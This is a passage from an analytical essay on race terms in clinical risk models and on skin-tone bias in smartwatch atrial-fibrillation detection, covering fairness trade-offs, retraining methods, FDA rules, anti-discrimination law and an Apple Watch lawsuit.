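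The result would be different if treatment were scarce. Coots and colleagues imagined that only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12% could get statins. Using race then raised the result for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from 533, because many people who missed out were far above the level of risk at which statins are worthwhile. Scarcity would matter in a similar way for a screening programme with a fixed number of watches to hand out, but not for a shop that sells watches to anyone.

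These figures may understate the effect of race in AF prediction, because the race term in CHARGE-AF is large. The model predicted a risk of 4.4% for the Black 70-year-old in the earlier example and 6.8% for the otherwise identical white patient. If the Black patient's true risk is also 6.8%, and monitoring is worthwhile at a risk of 5% or more, leaving 10,000 such patients unmonitored loses a benefit equivalent to 180 cases. Most people are not so close to the threshold, so the average loss across all patients would be much smaller.

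Coots and colleagues assumed that the models that included race were accurate. They warn that adding race could make a model's errors worse if a racial difference comes from differences in diagnosis rather than differences in disease.

### Race terms that compensate for worse data

A race term can also help Black patients. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied colorectal cancer, for which family history is a standard risk factor. Doctors record family history less reliably for Black patients. Some patients don't know their relatives' diagnoses, and some doctors don't ask. A record with no family history is therefore less reassuring for a Black patient than for a white one, but a model without race treats them the same.

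Zink and colleagues tested this on 77,836 adults in the American South, 69% of them Black. A reported family history raised the ten-year odds of cancer by 74% in white participants and not at all in Black participants. The researchers then built one model without race and one that included race and let the effect of family history differ by race. The figures below come from multiplying the published odds ratios of the model with race, with the odds for a white participant with no reported family history set to 1.

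| | No reported family history | Reported family history |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Black | 1.38 | 1.40 |

Adding race to the model raised the share of Black participants in the high-risk group, the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, from 66.1% to 74.4%. The model without race had underestimated their risk. The model with race was only slightly better at ranking Black participants by risk, scoring 0.611 compared with 0.608 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

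Under-reporting probably explains only a small part of the difference in the effect of family history. Suppose 10% of Black participants really have a family history, but only the observed 5.9% report it. The rest would make up about 4% of those with no reported history and raise that group's average odds of cancer by about 3%. The effect of a reported history would then fall from 74% to about 69%, not to zero. Wrong reports, other causes of cancer that matter more for Black participants, or chance must account for the remaining difference. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting may contribute. The model with race predicted better regardless of the explanation, but the reason is less clear than the paper's title suggests.

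*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* reports a similar result for cancer recurrence after surgery. Models that left out race missed a larger share of recurrences in minority patients than in white patients, and including race made the models fairer on several measures.

This argument probably doesn't work for AF risk scores. Zink and colleagues found cancers through surveys, cancer registries and death records, and colorectal cancer is usually diagnosed eventually, whereas AF can go undiagnosed for life. If Black patients see doctors less often, their records will lack some diagnoses of high blood pressure, and a race term would correct for this by raising their estimated risk. But their records will also lack some diagnoses of AF, and the same term will lower their estimated risk. In CHARGE-AF, the net effect is a large reduction in Black patients'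 estimated risk. Zink and colleagues warn that a race term may not help if the model learns from a biased outcome.

Hospital admission is another outcome that depends on doctors' decisions. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, published in August 2026, reports that adding race to a model for emergency patients may lead it to underestimate some groups' chance of admission. The paper concludes that race may be more useful for checking whether a model is fair than for making predictions.

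The argument works better for the watch itself, because missed diagnoses can't distort a detector that developers train on simultaneous ECGs. CHARGE-AF is a prognostic model, which estimates the chance of a future disease, while the watch's detector is a diagnostic model, which indicates a disease that is present now. *Including race in clinical algorithms can both reduce and increase health inequities* (Basu, 2023) evaluated both kinds of model and found effects in both directions.

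A weak light signal, on the other hand, is the kind of unreliable input that Zink and colleagues describe. Suppose 3% of wearers have AF and the watch has a specificity of 99%. If its sensitivity is 95%, someone who gets no alert still has a 0.16% chance of having AF. If a weak signal lowers the sensitivity to 80%, the chance is 0.62%, about four times as high. Wearers with a weak signal should therefore be less reassured when they get no alert. This is a reason to take signal quality into account, but not to use race, which predicts signal quality only loosely.

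### Whether a weak sensor is a race correction

Merid and Volpe argue that a sensor that works worse on dark skin is a subtle form of race correction. For example, suppose 300 Black wearers have AF and a fair system would detect 285 of them. A race term in the software could require stronger evidence from Black wearers, so that only 240 get an alert. Or 285 could get an alert, but doctors dismiss 45 of the alerts, believing AF is rare in Black patients. Or the sensor could fail to pick up a usable pulse in 45 more people, so that only 240 get an alert. In all three cases, 60 people with AF go undiagnosed instead of 15.

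| | Race term in the software | Doctors who discount alerts | Weaker signal on dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes the misses | Recorded race | Beliefs about race | Light absorption, or software that misreads the signal |
| Who loses out | Everyone recorded as Black | Everyone the doctor regards as Black | Dark-skinned wearers of any race |
| How to detect it | Change the recorded race and keep everything else the same | Show doctors identical alerts with different races | Compare alerts with ECGs by skin tone |
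| How to fix it | Refit the software without race | Require an ECG after every alert | Improve the sensor, the software or its training data |

The three causes have the same effects, but a remedy for one doesn't help with the others. Deleting race from the software of a watch with a weak sensor would not make it more accurate. If the company also stopped recording the race and skin tone of its test participants, nobody could measure the problem. Calling all three "race correction" makes it harder to see which remedy a device needs. Merid and Volpe are right, though, that a technical fault can reflect social choices. The signal is weaker on dark skin for physical reasons, but companies decide how many dark-skinned people to test and how large a performance gap to accept.

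Merid and Volpe also think doctors will be tempted to adjust how they read results from an unreliable sensor. That could happen, and doctors could easily adjust in the wrong direction. In the example with 3% AF, lowering sensitivity from 95% to 80% reduces PPV only from 75% to 71%, so an alert is almost as trustworthy as before. A doctor who has heard that watches work badly on dark skin should be less reassured when there is no alert, but has no good reason to dismiss an alert.

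Some of Merid and Volpe's points still hold. Their complaint that companies don't report accuracy by race still applies to nearly all of them. They also noted that researchers had looked for genes to explain the AF paradox, in which Black patients have more risk factors but fewer diagnoses, while nobody they knew of had examined bias among the doctors who make the diagnoses. The monitoring study by Heckbert and Austin, which Merid and Volpe cite only for a general statement about cardiovascular disparities, is some of the best evidence that doctors do miss more AF in Black patients. The two later reports of lower sensitivity in dark-skinned or Black participants are also consistent with their prediction, though each included few people.

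Their account of the devices is less exact. They write that a watch estimates an ECG waveform from the pulse and searches it for signs of AF, but a watch's software uses the intervals between beats or the pulse wave itself. They apply Fitbit's 98.2% agreement with the ECG to all participants, although it covers only the 225 people who had a further alert and a readable ECG while wearing a patch. They also cite a lawsuit over Fitbit's heart-rate readings during exercise, but its AF software doesn't analyse the pulse during exercise.

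Their evidence on skin tone is also weak. They cite a general book on artificial intelligence for the claim that green light measures signals accurately only on lighter skin. One of their two sources for the lower accuracy of wearables is a study of cameras that measure the pulse without touching the skin.

The research on heart rate is more mixed than their phrase "notoriously poor" suggests. Bent and colleagues found that error did not rise steadily as skin got darker. At rest, the average error was largest for the darkest skin, type VI (10.6 beats per minute), but smallest for the next darkest, type V (8.6). During activity, it was largest for type IV. Colvonen (2021), in *Response To*, objected that this contradicted earlier studies, which had found larger errors on darker skin, especially during exercise. According to Setchfield and colleagues, Colvonen attributed the result to a small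 sample and unreliable ratings of skin type.

These criticisms are reasonable, but a small sample with poor ratings can't show that a gap exists either. *The digital divide in cardiovascular care*, a January 2026 article, concludes from limited evidence that skin tone doesn't appear to affect heart-rate measurement significantly, and warns against overgeneralising. That warning applies both to claims that a gap exists and to claims that it doesn't, because accurate heart rates don't guarantee accurate AF detection.

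### Replacing race with the measured cause

Both sides discuss measures that could replace race. Vyas and colleagues mention a proposal to replace race in a kidney-donor score with a test for variants of a single gene, *APOL1*, which is linked to ancestry. Manski expects that knowledge of patients' DNA and environment could make race unnecessary. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) recommends algorithms that account for social and environmental conditions, including structural racism, instead of using race as a proxy for biology. *Clinical algorithms should use social factors instead of race*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Boston University researchers suggested replacing race in a heart-disease calculator with access to health care, education and economic position.

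Nobody yet knows which causes to measure when estimating AF risk. Premature atrial beats and the size of the left atrium are good candidates, because a clinic can measure both in anyone. Social factors are harder to use. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have untreated high blood pressure, which raises the risk of AF, but will also have fewer ECGs, which lowers the chance of a diagnosis. A model trained on diagnosed AF could therefore wrongly associate poor access to health care with a lower risk of AF.

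The watch could adjust for skin tone or signal quality instead of race. Adjusting for self-reported skin tone would target the suspected cause more closely than adjusting for race. But people rate their own skin inconsistently, and melanin is only one of several things that weaken the signal, so a skin-tone setting would not help a light-skinned person with a loose strap. Critics' objections to race correction would also partly apply, because the software would still treat people differently according to a visible trait.

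Using signal quality instead avoids these problems and comes closest to directly measuring what goes wrong. The software can measure the strength of the pulse relative to the noise in every reading, without knowing anything about the wearer, and can respond to a poor signal in the same way whatever the cause.

A rule that responds to poor signal quality does not help when the software misclassifies a clear signal. In the FibriCheck phone study, the software missed AF in some recordings from people with dark skin, but a technician recognised it in most of them, so such a rule would have made little difference.

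Companies therefore still need to record skin tone in their tests, even if their software never uses it. Leaving a trait out of the software doesn't guarantee that the trait has no effect on its results. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that machine-learning models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Vyas and colleagues similarly distinguish between using race to describe differences between groups, which they consider vital, and using it to decide an individual's care.

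### Equal sensitivity or equal PPV

If the software detects a weak signal and the sensor can't do any better, the software can still lower its alert threshold, the amount of irregularity it requires before it warns the wearer. A lower threshold catches more AF but causes more false alerts, because noise makes a regular pulse look irregular. The table gives an invented example for 10,000 wearers, 300 of whom have AF.

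| | Strong signal | Weak signal, same threshold | Weak signal, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| People with AF who get an alert | 285 | 240 | 285 |
| People with AF who are missed | 15 | 60 | 15 |
| False alerts | 97 | 97 | 291 |
| PPV | 75% | 71% | 49% |

The lower threshold finds the 45 people whose AF would have been missed because of a weak signal, but it triples the number of false alerts. Whether this is fair depends on the definition of fairness. Equal sensitivity means that people with AF are equally likely to get an alert whichever group they belong to, while equal PPV means that people who get an alert are equally likely to have AF. With the lower threshold, wearers with weak signals have the same sensitivity as everyone else, but only half of their alerts are correct. With the same threshold for everyone,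 PPV is nearly equal, but the watch misses four times as many people with weak signals.

The software could satisfy both definitions by discarding some of the data from wearers with strong signals until their results were as bad as the other group's. It would then miss atrial fibrillation in 45 more of those wearers without helping anyone. A target therefore needs to include a minimum acceptable sensitivity as well as equality between groups.

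The definitions can conflict even if the sensor works equally well on everyone, because PPV also depends on how common AF is. In the earlier example, the same watch had a PPV of 75% in a group where 3% of people had AF and 59% in a group where 1.5% did. To raise the second group's PPV to 75%, the software would have to halve false alerts in that group. With the same signal, it could do so only by requiring more irregularity before sending an alert, so it would miss more AF in that group.

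The same problem arises outside medicine. Manski describes the economist Jeff Dominitz's 2003 analysis of police searching cars for drugs. If crime rates differ between races, the police can't equalise every measure of fairness at once, including the rates at which they detain innocent people and catch guilty ones. Computer scientists later proved similar results for algorithms.

A third approach is to treat people with the same chance of AF the same way. The software would send an alert whenever the wearer's chance of having AF is high enough to justify an ECG, regardless of signal quality. In the table, lowering the threshold for weak signals adds 45 correct alerts and 194 false ones, so 19% of the extra alerts are correct. If the same change for strong signals raised sensitivity only from 95% to 97%, it would add 6 correct alerts and 194 false ones, so 3% of the extra alerts would be correct.

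If doctors and wearers agree that an ECG is worthwhile at a 10% chance of AF, the software should lower the threshold for weak signals and keep it the same for strong ones. This applies one rule to everyone and gives wearers with weak signals the extra alerts they need, without using race or skin tone. The 10% level is a judgement, because an ECG is cheap and safe, but 194 more healthy people would worry, and some would have unnecessary appointments or treatment. At 25%, the software would send none of the extra alerts, and the gap in sensitivity would remain.

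This rule doesn't completely remove race from the debate, because the chance that an irregular pulse is AF depends partly on how common AF is among similar people. If a company took AF rates for each race from medical records, a Black wearer would need a more irregular pulse than a white wearer to get the same alert. Even with a perfect sensor, the software would contain a race correction based on missed diagnoses. A company can avoid this by using one rate for all races, or rates from studies that monitored everyone in the same way.

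The choice of groups to compare matters as much as the choice of measure. Manski points out that equality between racial groups is compatible with extreme inequality within each group. A watch could therefore have equal average sensitivity in Black and white wearers but miss most of the AF in people with the darkest skin, which only a comparison by measured skin tone would reveal.

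## Changes to devices and the rules for testing them

Manufacturers can strengthen the light signal, retrain their software, confirm alerts with an ECG or warn wearers when readings fail. Few researchers have tested these remedies for AF by skin tone, and the most detailed retraining experiment measured heart rate in men and women. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AF-alert software before companies can sell it, but its rule sets no requirements for the race or skin tone of test participants. The FDA's guidance on skin tone covers pulse oximeters, not rhythm detection, and was still a draft in October 2026.

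### Strengthening the light signal

| Remedy | Main cost | Tested for |
|---|---|---|
| Brighter or adaptive light | Battery life | In use for AF, separate effect unknown |
| Longer wavelengths | Smaller pulse signal | Heart rate |
| Extra sensors | Hardware, more discarded readings | AF (rejecting noisy readings), blood pressure |
| Reweighted training data | Sometimes lower accuracy | Heart rate, by sex |
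| Review by a technician | Staff time and delay | AF, by skin tone |
| Confirmation by ECG | Effort for the wearer | AF, all wearers together |
| Telling the wearer about poor signals | More notifications | AF, but only the software that rejects the signals |

In the earlier example, a light 2.2 times as bright restored the pulse signal on dark skin. The extra battery power this takes depends on how long the light is on. Apple's original AF software took a one-minute reading about every four hours, according to Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature*, a copy of the FDA's 2018 decision. That is about six minutes of light a day, so doubling the brightness would use little extra power. It would use much more with Fitbit's software, which analyses the pulse continuously while the wearer is still.

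Apple Watches already adjust their light, and Apple found no clinically relevant difference between skin tones, which is consistent with the adjustment working. But Apple has not reported how the watch performs with the adjustment switched off, so the adjustment's contribution is unknown.

Melanin absorbs less light at longer wavelengths, such as red or infrared, than at green ones, but so does blood, so the pulsing share of the light is smaller. If 37% of green light survives both crossings of dark epidermis, as in the earlier example, and 74% of a longer wavelength does, the longer wavelength gives a stronger pulse only if the pulsing share falls by less than half. If the share falls from 1% to 0.3%, the pulse shrinks from 3.7 units to 2.2. A watch could carry both kinds of light and use whichever gives the clearer pulse. Early Apple Watches had infrared as well as green lights, but Apple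 and Samsung describe their AF sensors as using green.

Extra sensors mostly help software identify readings to reject. Samsung's AF software uses a motion sensor, among others, to exclude noisy tachograms (FDA (2023)). This prevents errors but can't recover a pulse that the light sensor missed. In their review of optical blood-pressure measurement, *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG*, Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues (2026) report that adding an ECG or motion data can make estimates more robust but requires more hardware and more work from the user.

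A watch with an ECG function could use it to check its own light sensor. While the wearer records a 30-second ECG, the watch could time the same beats with the light sensor and count how many the sensor misses. This would measure the sensor's error for each wearer without any data on skin tone. However, it would understate errors in daily life because people hold unusually still during an ECG.

### Retraining the software

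If the software misreads usable signals from dark skin, as the FibriCheck phone study suggests, developers can change how they train it. In *FairTune*, Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025) tested three such changes, but only for heart rate and only for differences between men and women. They started with PPG-GPT, a neural network trained on more than 200 million segments of pulse signal, mostly from intensive care. They trained it further on one of three smaller datasets, from wrist sensors, phone cameras or intensive-care monitors, and tested it on another.

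Inverse-frequency weighting shows the network examples from the smaller group more often. GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever group currently has the larger error. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict a person's sex from the first network's internal data, and trains the first network to make that prediction fail. Each cell in the table gives the average error, then the gap between the errors for men and women, both in beats per minute.

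| Trained on → tested on | No correction | Inverse-frequency weighting | GroupDRO | Adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist → phone | 19.2 / 2.4 | 13.4 / 1.3 | 15.5 / 0.7 | 14.5 / 0.7 |
| Wrist → intensive care | 24.7 / 0.8 | 22.7 / 1.1 | 22.5 / 1.2 | 22.7 / 1.2 |
| Phone → wrist | 17.6 / 7.0 | 17.7 / 6.9 | 18.2 / 7.1 | 19.5 / 7.2 |
| Phone → intensive care | 24.7 / 0.85 | 24.6 / 0.86 | 20.1 / 1.9 | 24.9 / 0.89 |
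| Intensive care → phone | 18.7 / 4.9 | 29.6 / 3.8 | 37.0 / 2.0 | 27.2 / 4.9 |
| Intensive care → wrist | 35.0 / 6.8 | 25.2 / 7.6 | 42.2 / 7.3 | 36.5 / 8.0 |

The results only partly support the claim in the paper's abstract that the first two methods significantly reduce the gaps without harming accuracy. Inverse-frequency weighting narrowed the gap in three of the six tests, once by only 0.1 beats per minute, and GroupDRO narrowed it in two. The clearest improvement came in the move from wrist to phone, where every method reduced both the error and the gap. But the 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected gap in that test ran from −0.2 to 5.0, so the improvement could be due to chance.

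In the move from intensive care to phone, GroupDRO cut the gap in error between men and women by more than half, but the network's average error rose for both, from 16.2 to 36.1 beats per minute in men and from 21.1 to 37.9 in women. A company that judged its software only by the gap between groups would count this as an improvement.

The results are better when the training and test data come from the same source. On the wrist data, inverse-frequency weighting narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.30 beats per minute while the average error stayed at 4.3. This case is closer to that of manufacturers, who usually train on signals from their own sensor.

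The experiment may understate how much reweighting could do for skin tone, because its data already had similar numbers of men and women. Inverse-frequency weighting gives each example a weight of 1 ÷ (2f), where f is its group's share of the data. On the wrist data, the weights were about 0.9 for women and 1.1 for men, so reweighting changed little. If only 5% of recordings came from people with dark skin, each of those recordings would get a weight of 10 and each of the others about 0.53.

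In the earlier training example, training favoured a change that removed 9.5 errors on light skin and added 5 on dark skin. With these weights, the benefit would count as 5 and the harm as 50, so training would no longer favour the change.

But reweighting adds no new people to the training data. If the 5% consists of 50 recordings from five people, the network trains on those five people more heavily and may learn their peculiarities instead of the general features of pulse signals on dark skin. Potail and colleagues describe a related problem in blood-pressure research, where recordings from one person often end up in both the training and the test data. The network can then recognise the person, so its measured accuracy is much higher than it would be on new people. A company that claims to have closed a skin-tone gap should therefore test on people whose recordings were not used in training.

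Recruiting more dark-skinned participants is more reliable but costs more. Federated learning lets hospitals or devices train a shared model without pooling their data. It could reach more varied populations, but Potail and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that it improves blood-pressure estimates.

None of this shows whether retraining improves AF detection. Panchumarthi and colleagues cut the signals into one-second windows, which usually contain only one or two beats, too few to judge a rhythm. They also point out that skin-tone bias, unlike bias between men and women, starts in the sensor.

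Some companies already sell software meant to reduce differences by skin tone in other measurements. Medtronic says its Nell-EQ processor for pulse oximeters supports more consistent oxygen and pulse-rate readings across skin tones. Detecting AF is a different task, so evidence about that processor would not show whether a similar approach helps AF alerts.

### Confirming alerts and reporting poor signals

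Technician review recovered most of the AF that FibriCheck missed on dark skin, and it is the only remedy here whose benefit for AF detection has been measured by skin tone. Confirmation by ECG corrects false alerts but not missed AF. Samsung's watch prompts the wearer to record an ECG after an irregular-rhythm alert. In the watch's main test, the alerts had a sensitivity of 68.0% (95% confidence interval 60.5% to 75.5%) and a specificity of 98.8%.

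If 10,000 people wore this watch and 300 of them had AF, it would alert 204 people with AF and about 116 without it. The ECG could rule out AF in most of the 116, but the other 96 people with AF would get no alert and so no prompt to take an ECG. If dark skin lowers the watch's sensitivity, more people with AF would go without that prompt.

The ECG can also fail to confirm real AF. Samsung's software labels a recording as AF only if the heart rate is between 50 and 120 beats per minute, and otherwise marks it inconclusive. The heart rate in untreated AF is often above 120. A doctor can still read the tracing, so the watch should not present an inconclusive result as reassuring.

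A company could do more for people with weak light signals by prompting them to take ECGs at regular times, without waiting for an alert. If someone is in AF 5% of the time, a single ECG has a 5% chance of catching it. With one ECG a day for 30 days, the chance rises to about 79% if the days are independent, but it would be lower if the episodes cluster on a few days. Many people would also stop responding to a daily prompt.

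Software could also notify wearers when it has too little data. Under Apple's original rule, someone with fewer than five usable tachograms in 48 hours could not have received an alert, whatever their heart rhythm. But the watch never showed users its failed readings, according to the 2018 FDA decision. A weekly count of usable readings would let wearers distinguish "no sign of AF" from "too little data".

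Apple tested whether people find a lack of alerts reassuring. Of 37 participants, 36 indicated that it would not affect their medical decisions. But they answered about an hour after setting up the app, and people who have worn the watch for two years without an alert might behave differently. Notices about poor signals would also have a drawback, since loose straps and restless nights would trigger many of them.

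### What the FDA requires of AF alerts

The Federal Register's *Classification of the Photoplethysmograph Analysis Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022) sets out the rule for AF alerts that people can use without a prescription. The FDA created the category in September 2018 to clear Apple's software. It placed such software in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and attached these conditions:

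- clinical testing of the detection algorithm "under anticipated conditions of use"
- checks of the software and its hazards
- laboratory tests showing that the device can tell whether the pulse signal is good enough
- tests showing that users understand the results and know when to seek care
- labelling that describes the clinical test and the situations in which the device may perform worse than expected

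The conditions don't specify who must take part in the clinical test. The FDA's conditions for at least one other optical device, the Gili Pro BioSensor, do require clinical data "representative of the intended use population" and a justification for any limits on the sample (Innolitics' *Gili Pro BioSensor*).

The FDA's rule lists missed irregular rhythms caused by a weak pulse signal as a risk, and addresses it through clinical tests, user tests and labelling. It doesn't require the watch to tell wearers when readings are failing. A manufacturer that found lower accuracy on dark skin would probably have to mention it in the labelling, but the rule doesn't require manufacturers to check for such a difference.

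The FDA can still require more in individual reviews. Apple's 2023 clearance, which Innolitics reproduces, includes a commitment to minimum numbers by race and skin tone, but that commitment does not apply to Apple's competitors.

Apple's clinical study for the first clearance would not meet a strict standard of representativeness, because 80% of its 269 participants were men. The share of irregular tachograms that coincided with AF also fell short of the preset goal, and the FDA relied on secondary analyses to conclude that the software worked.

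Later companies can use a simpler route, showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Samsung did this in 2023 by comparing its software with Apple's 2018 version. Samsung's software had a sensitivity of 68.0%, compared with 47.9% for Apple's, but Samsung's summary contains no results by race or skin tone. A product can therefore qualify by matching an older product's overall accuracy, even if it works much worse in one group.

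Samsung's test was large, with 888 people enrolled and 810 analysed, but the width of the confidence interval suggests that only about 150 had AF. By the formula used earlier, detecting a drop in sensitivity from 68% to 58% would take about 360 people with AF in each group. If tests had to report results by skin tone but didn't have to include more participants, the results would be too imprecise to show most differences between groups.

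### The draft guidance on skin tone

The FDA has moved further on pulse oximeters. Its draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), issued on 7 January, followed advisory meetings in 2022 and 2024. According to OR Manager (2025), it recommends that manufacturers recruit more varied participants, assess accuracy across skin tones, and measure skin tone with both the Monk scale and an objective method. According to MedTech Dive, the draft also recommends that companies re-evaluate oximeters already on sale, and the FDA plans to list online the oximeters labelled as performing equally well across groups.

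FDA guidance is not binding, and this document is not yet final. The agency put finalising it on its second-tier list for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It will publish the documents on that list if it has the resources.

The FDA still clears devices on the basis of small tests. In July 2026 it cleared the LifeLens Physiological Monitor, a wearable patch that measures blood oxygen among other things. The company had compared the patch's oxygen readings with blood samples from 29 people of varied skin tones (FDA (2026)), but the public summary does not list accuracy separately for each skin tone.

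The draft covers five product categories, all of them oximeters, so it doesn't apply to AF-alert software, which is in a different category. It also excludes oximeters sold for general wellness, so it may not cover a smartwatch's oxygen readings either.

The closest equivalent for rhythm detection is a separate January 2025 draft on medical devices that use AI. It includes advice on minimising algorithmic bias and would be relevant to neural networks like Apple's. Finalising it is among the FDA's top priorities for the year, but it is general and lacks the oximeter draft's specific instructions on measuring skin tone.

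### Anti-discrimination law and European rules

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools", which include any tool, automated or not, that a clinic or hospital uses in clinical decisions. Since May 2025, clinics and hospitals covered by the rule have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

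A clinic that uses CHARGE-AF to choose whom to monitor would have to consider the score's race term. The duty to identify tools would not cover a watch whose light sensor works badly on dark skin, because race is not an input. The general ban on discrimination could still apply to how a clinic uses the watch. The rule binds health providers and insurers that receive federal money, so it would not normally apply to a company that only sells watches to consumers.

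The health department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule, largely by investigating complaints. It is unclear how actively the office does so for decision tools. A patient who never got a monitor is unlikely to know that a score was the reason, so few are likely to complain. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the ruling did not concern decision tools.

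In Europe, the AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a requirement on skin tone. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, must check for bias and use data that adequately represent the people on whom the system will be used, but the Act does not set a minimum number of dark-skinned participants. It also lets them process data on race or ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

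### The Apple Watch lawsuit

In December 2022 Alex Morales, a New York customer, filed a proposed class action, *Morales v. Apple*, over the Apple Watch's blood-oxygen sensor. He alleged that the sensor was less accurate on dark skin and that Apple had not told buyers. A federal judge in Manhattan dismissed the case in August 2023, before any trial of the evidence, so the dismissal doesn't show that the sensor works equally well on all skin tones.

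It also doesn't protect companies from every claim about AF alerts. A customer would need data on how well the particular watch detects AF, not data on oximeters. The small studies published so far would be weak support. But Apple has reported that its AF software performed no differently across skin types. A specific statement like this is easier to test in court than silence, so companies have a legal reason to publish less about skin tone unless regulators require it.

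### Responsible innovation in health

Merid and Volpe propose that manufacturers go beyond minimum legal standards by designing and testing wearables according to responsible innovation in health, a framework that Silva and colleagues introduced in 2018. It consists of questions about an innovation's value in five areas: population health, the health system, the economy, the organisation that makes it, and the environment. The questions include whether a product addresses a relevant health problem, promotes equity, and reduces the ethical, legal and social problems it may cause.

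The questions have some clear consequences for AF alerts, though Merid and Volpe don't turn them into a test protocol. To answer the population health questions, a manufacturer would have to find out before release whether its watch misses more AF or loses more readings on dark skin. To answer the health system questions, it would have to consider whether people who get an alert can get an ECG, since most of those alerted in the Apple and Fitbit trials did not return a usable one. The organisational questions could lead it to open its algorithm to outside auditors, which would address Merid and Volpe's complaint about proprietary software.

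The framework's main weakness for this purpose is that it sets no threshold for excluding a device. Merid and Volpe suggest that innovations causing the kind of harm associated with race correction could be judged irresponsible and excluded from further development and use. Suppose a watch detects 90% of AF in light-skinned wearers and 75% in dark-skinned ones. Withdrawing it would remove the gap, but dark-skinned wearers would lose a device that detects most of their AF. Requiring the company to publish the gap and improve the watch by a fixed date would put pressure on the company and let wearers keep the watch in the meantime.
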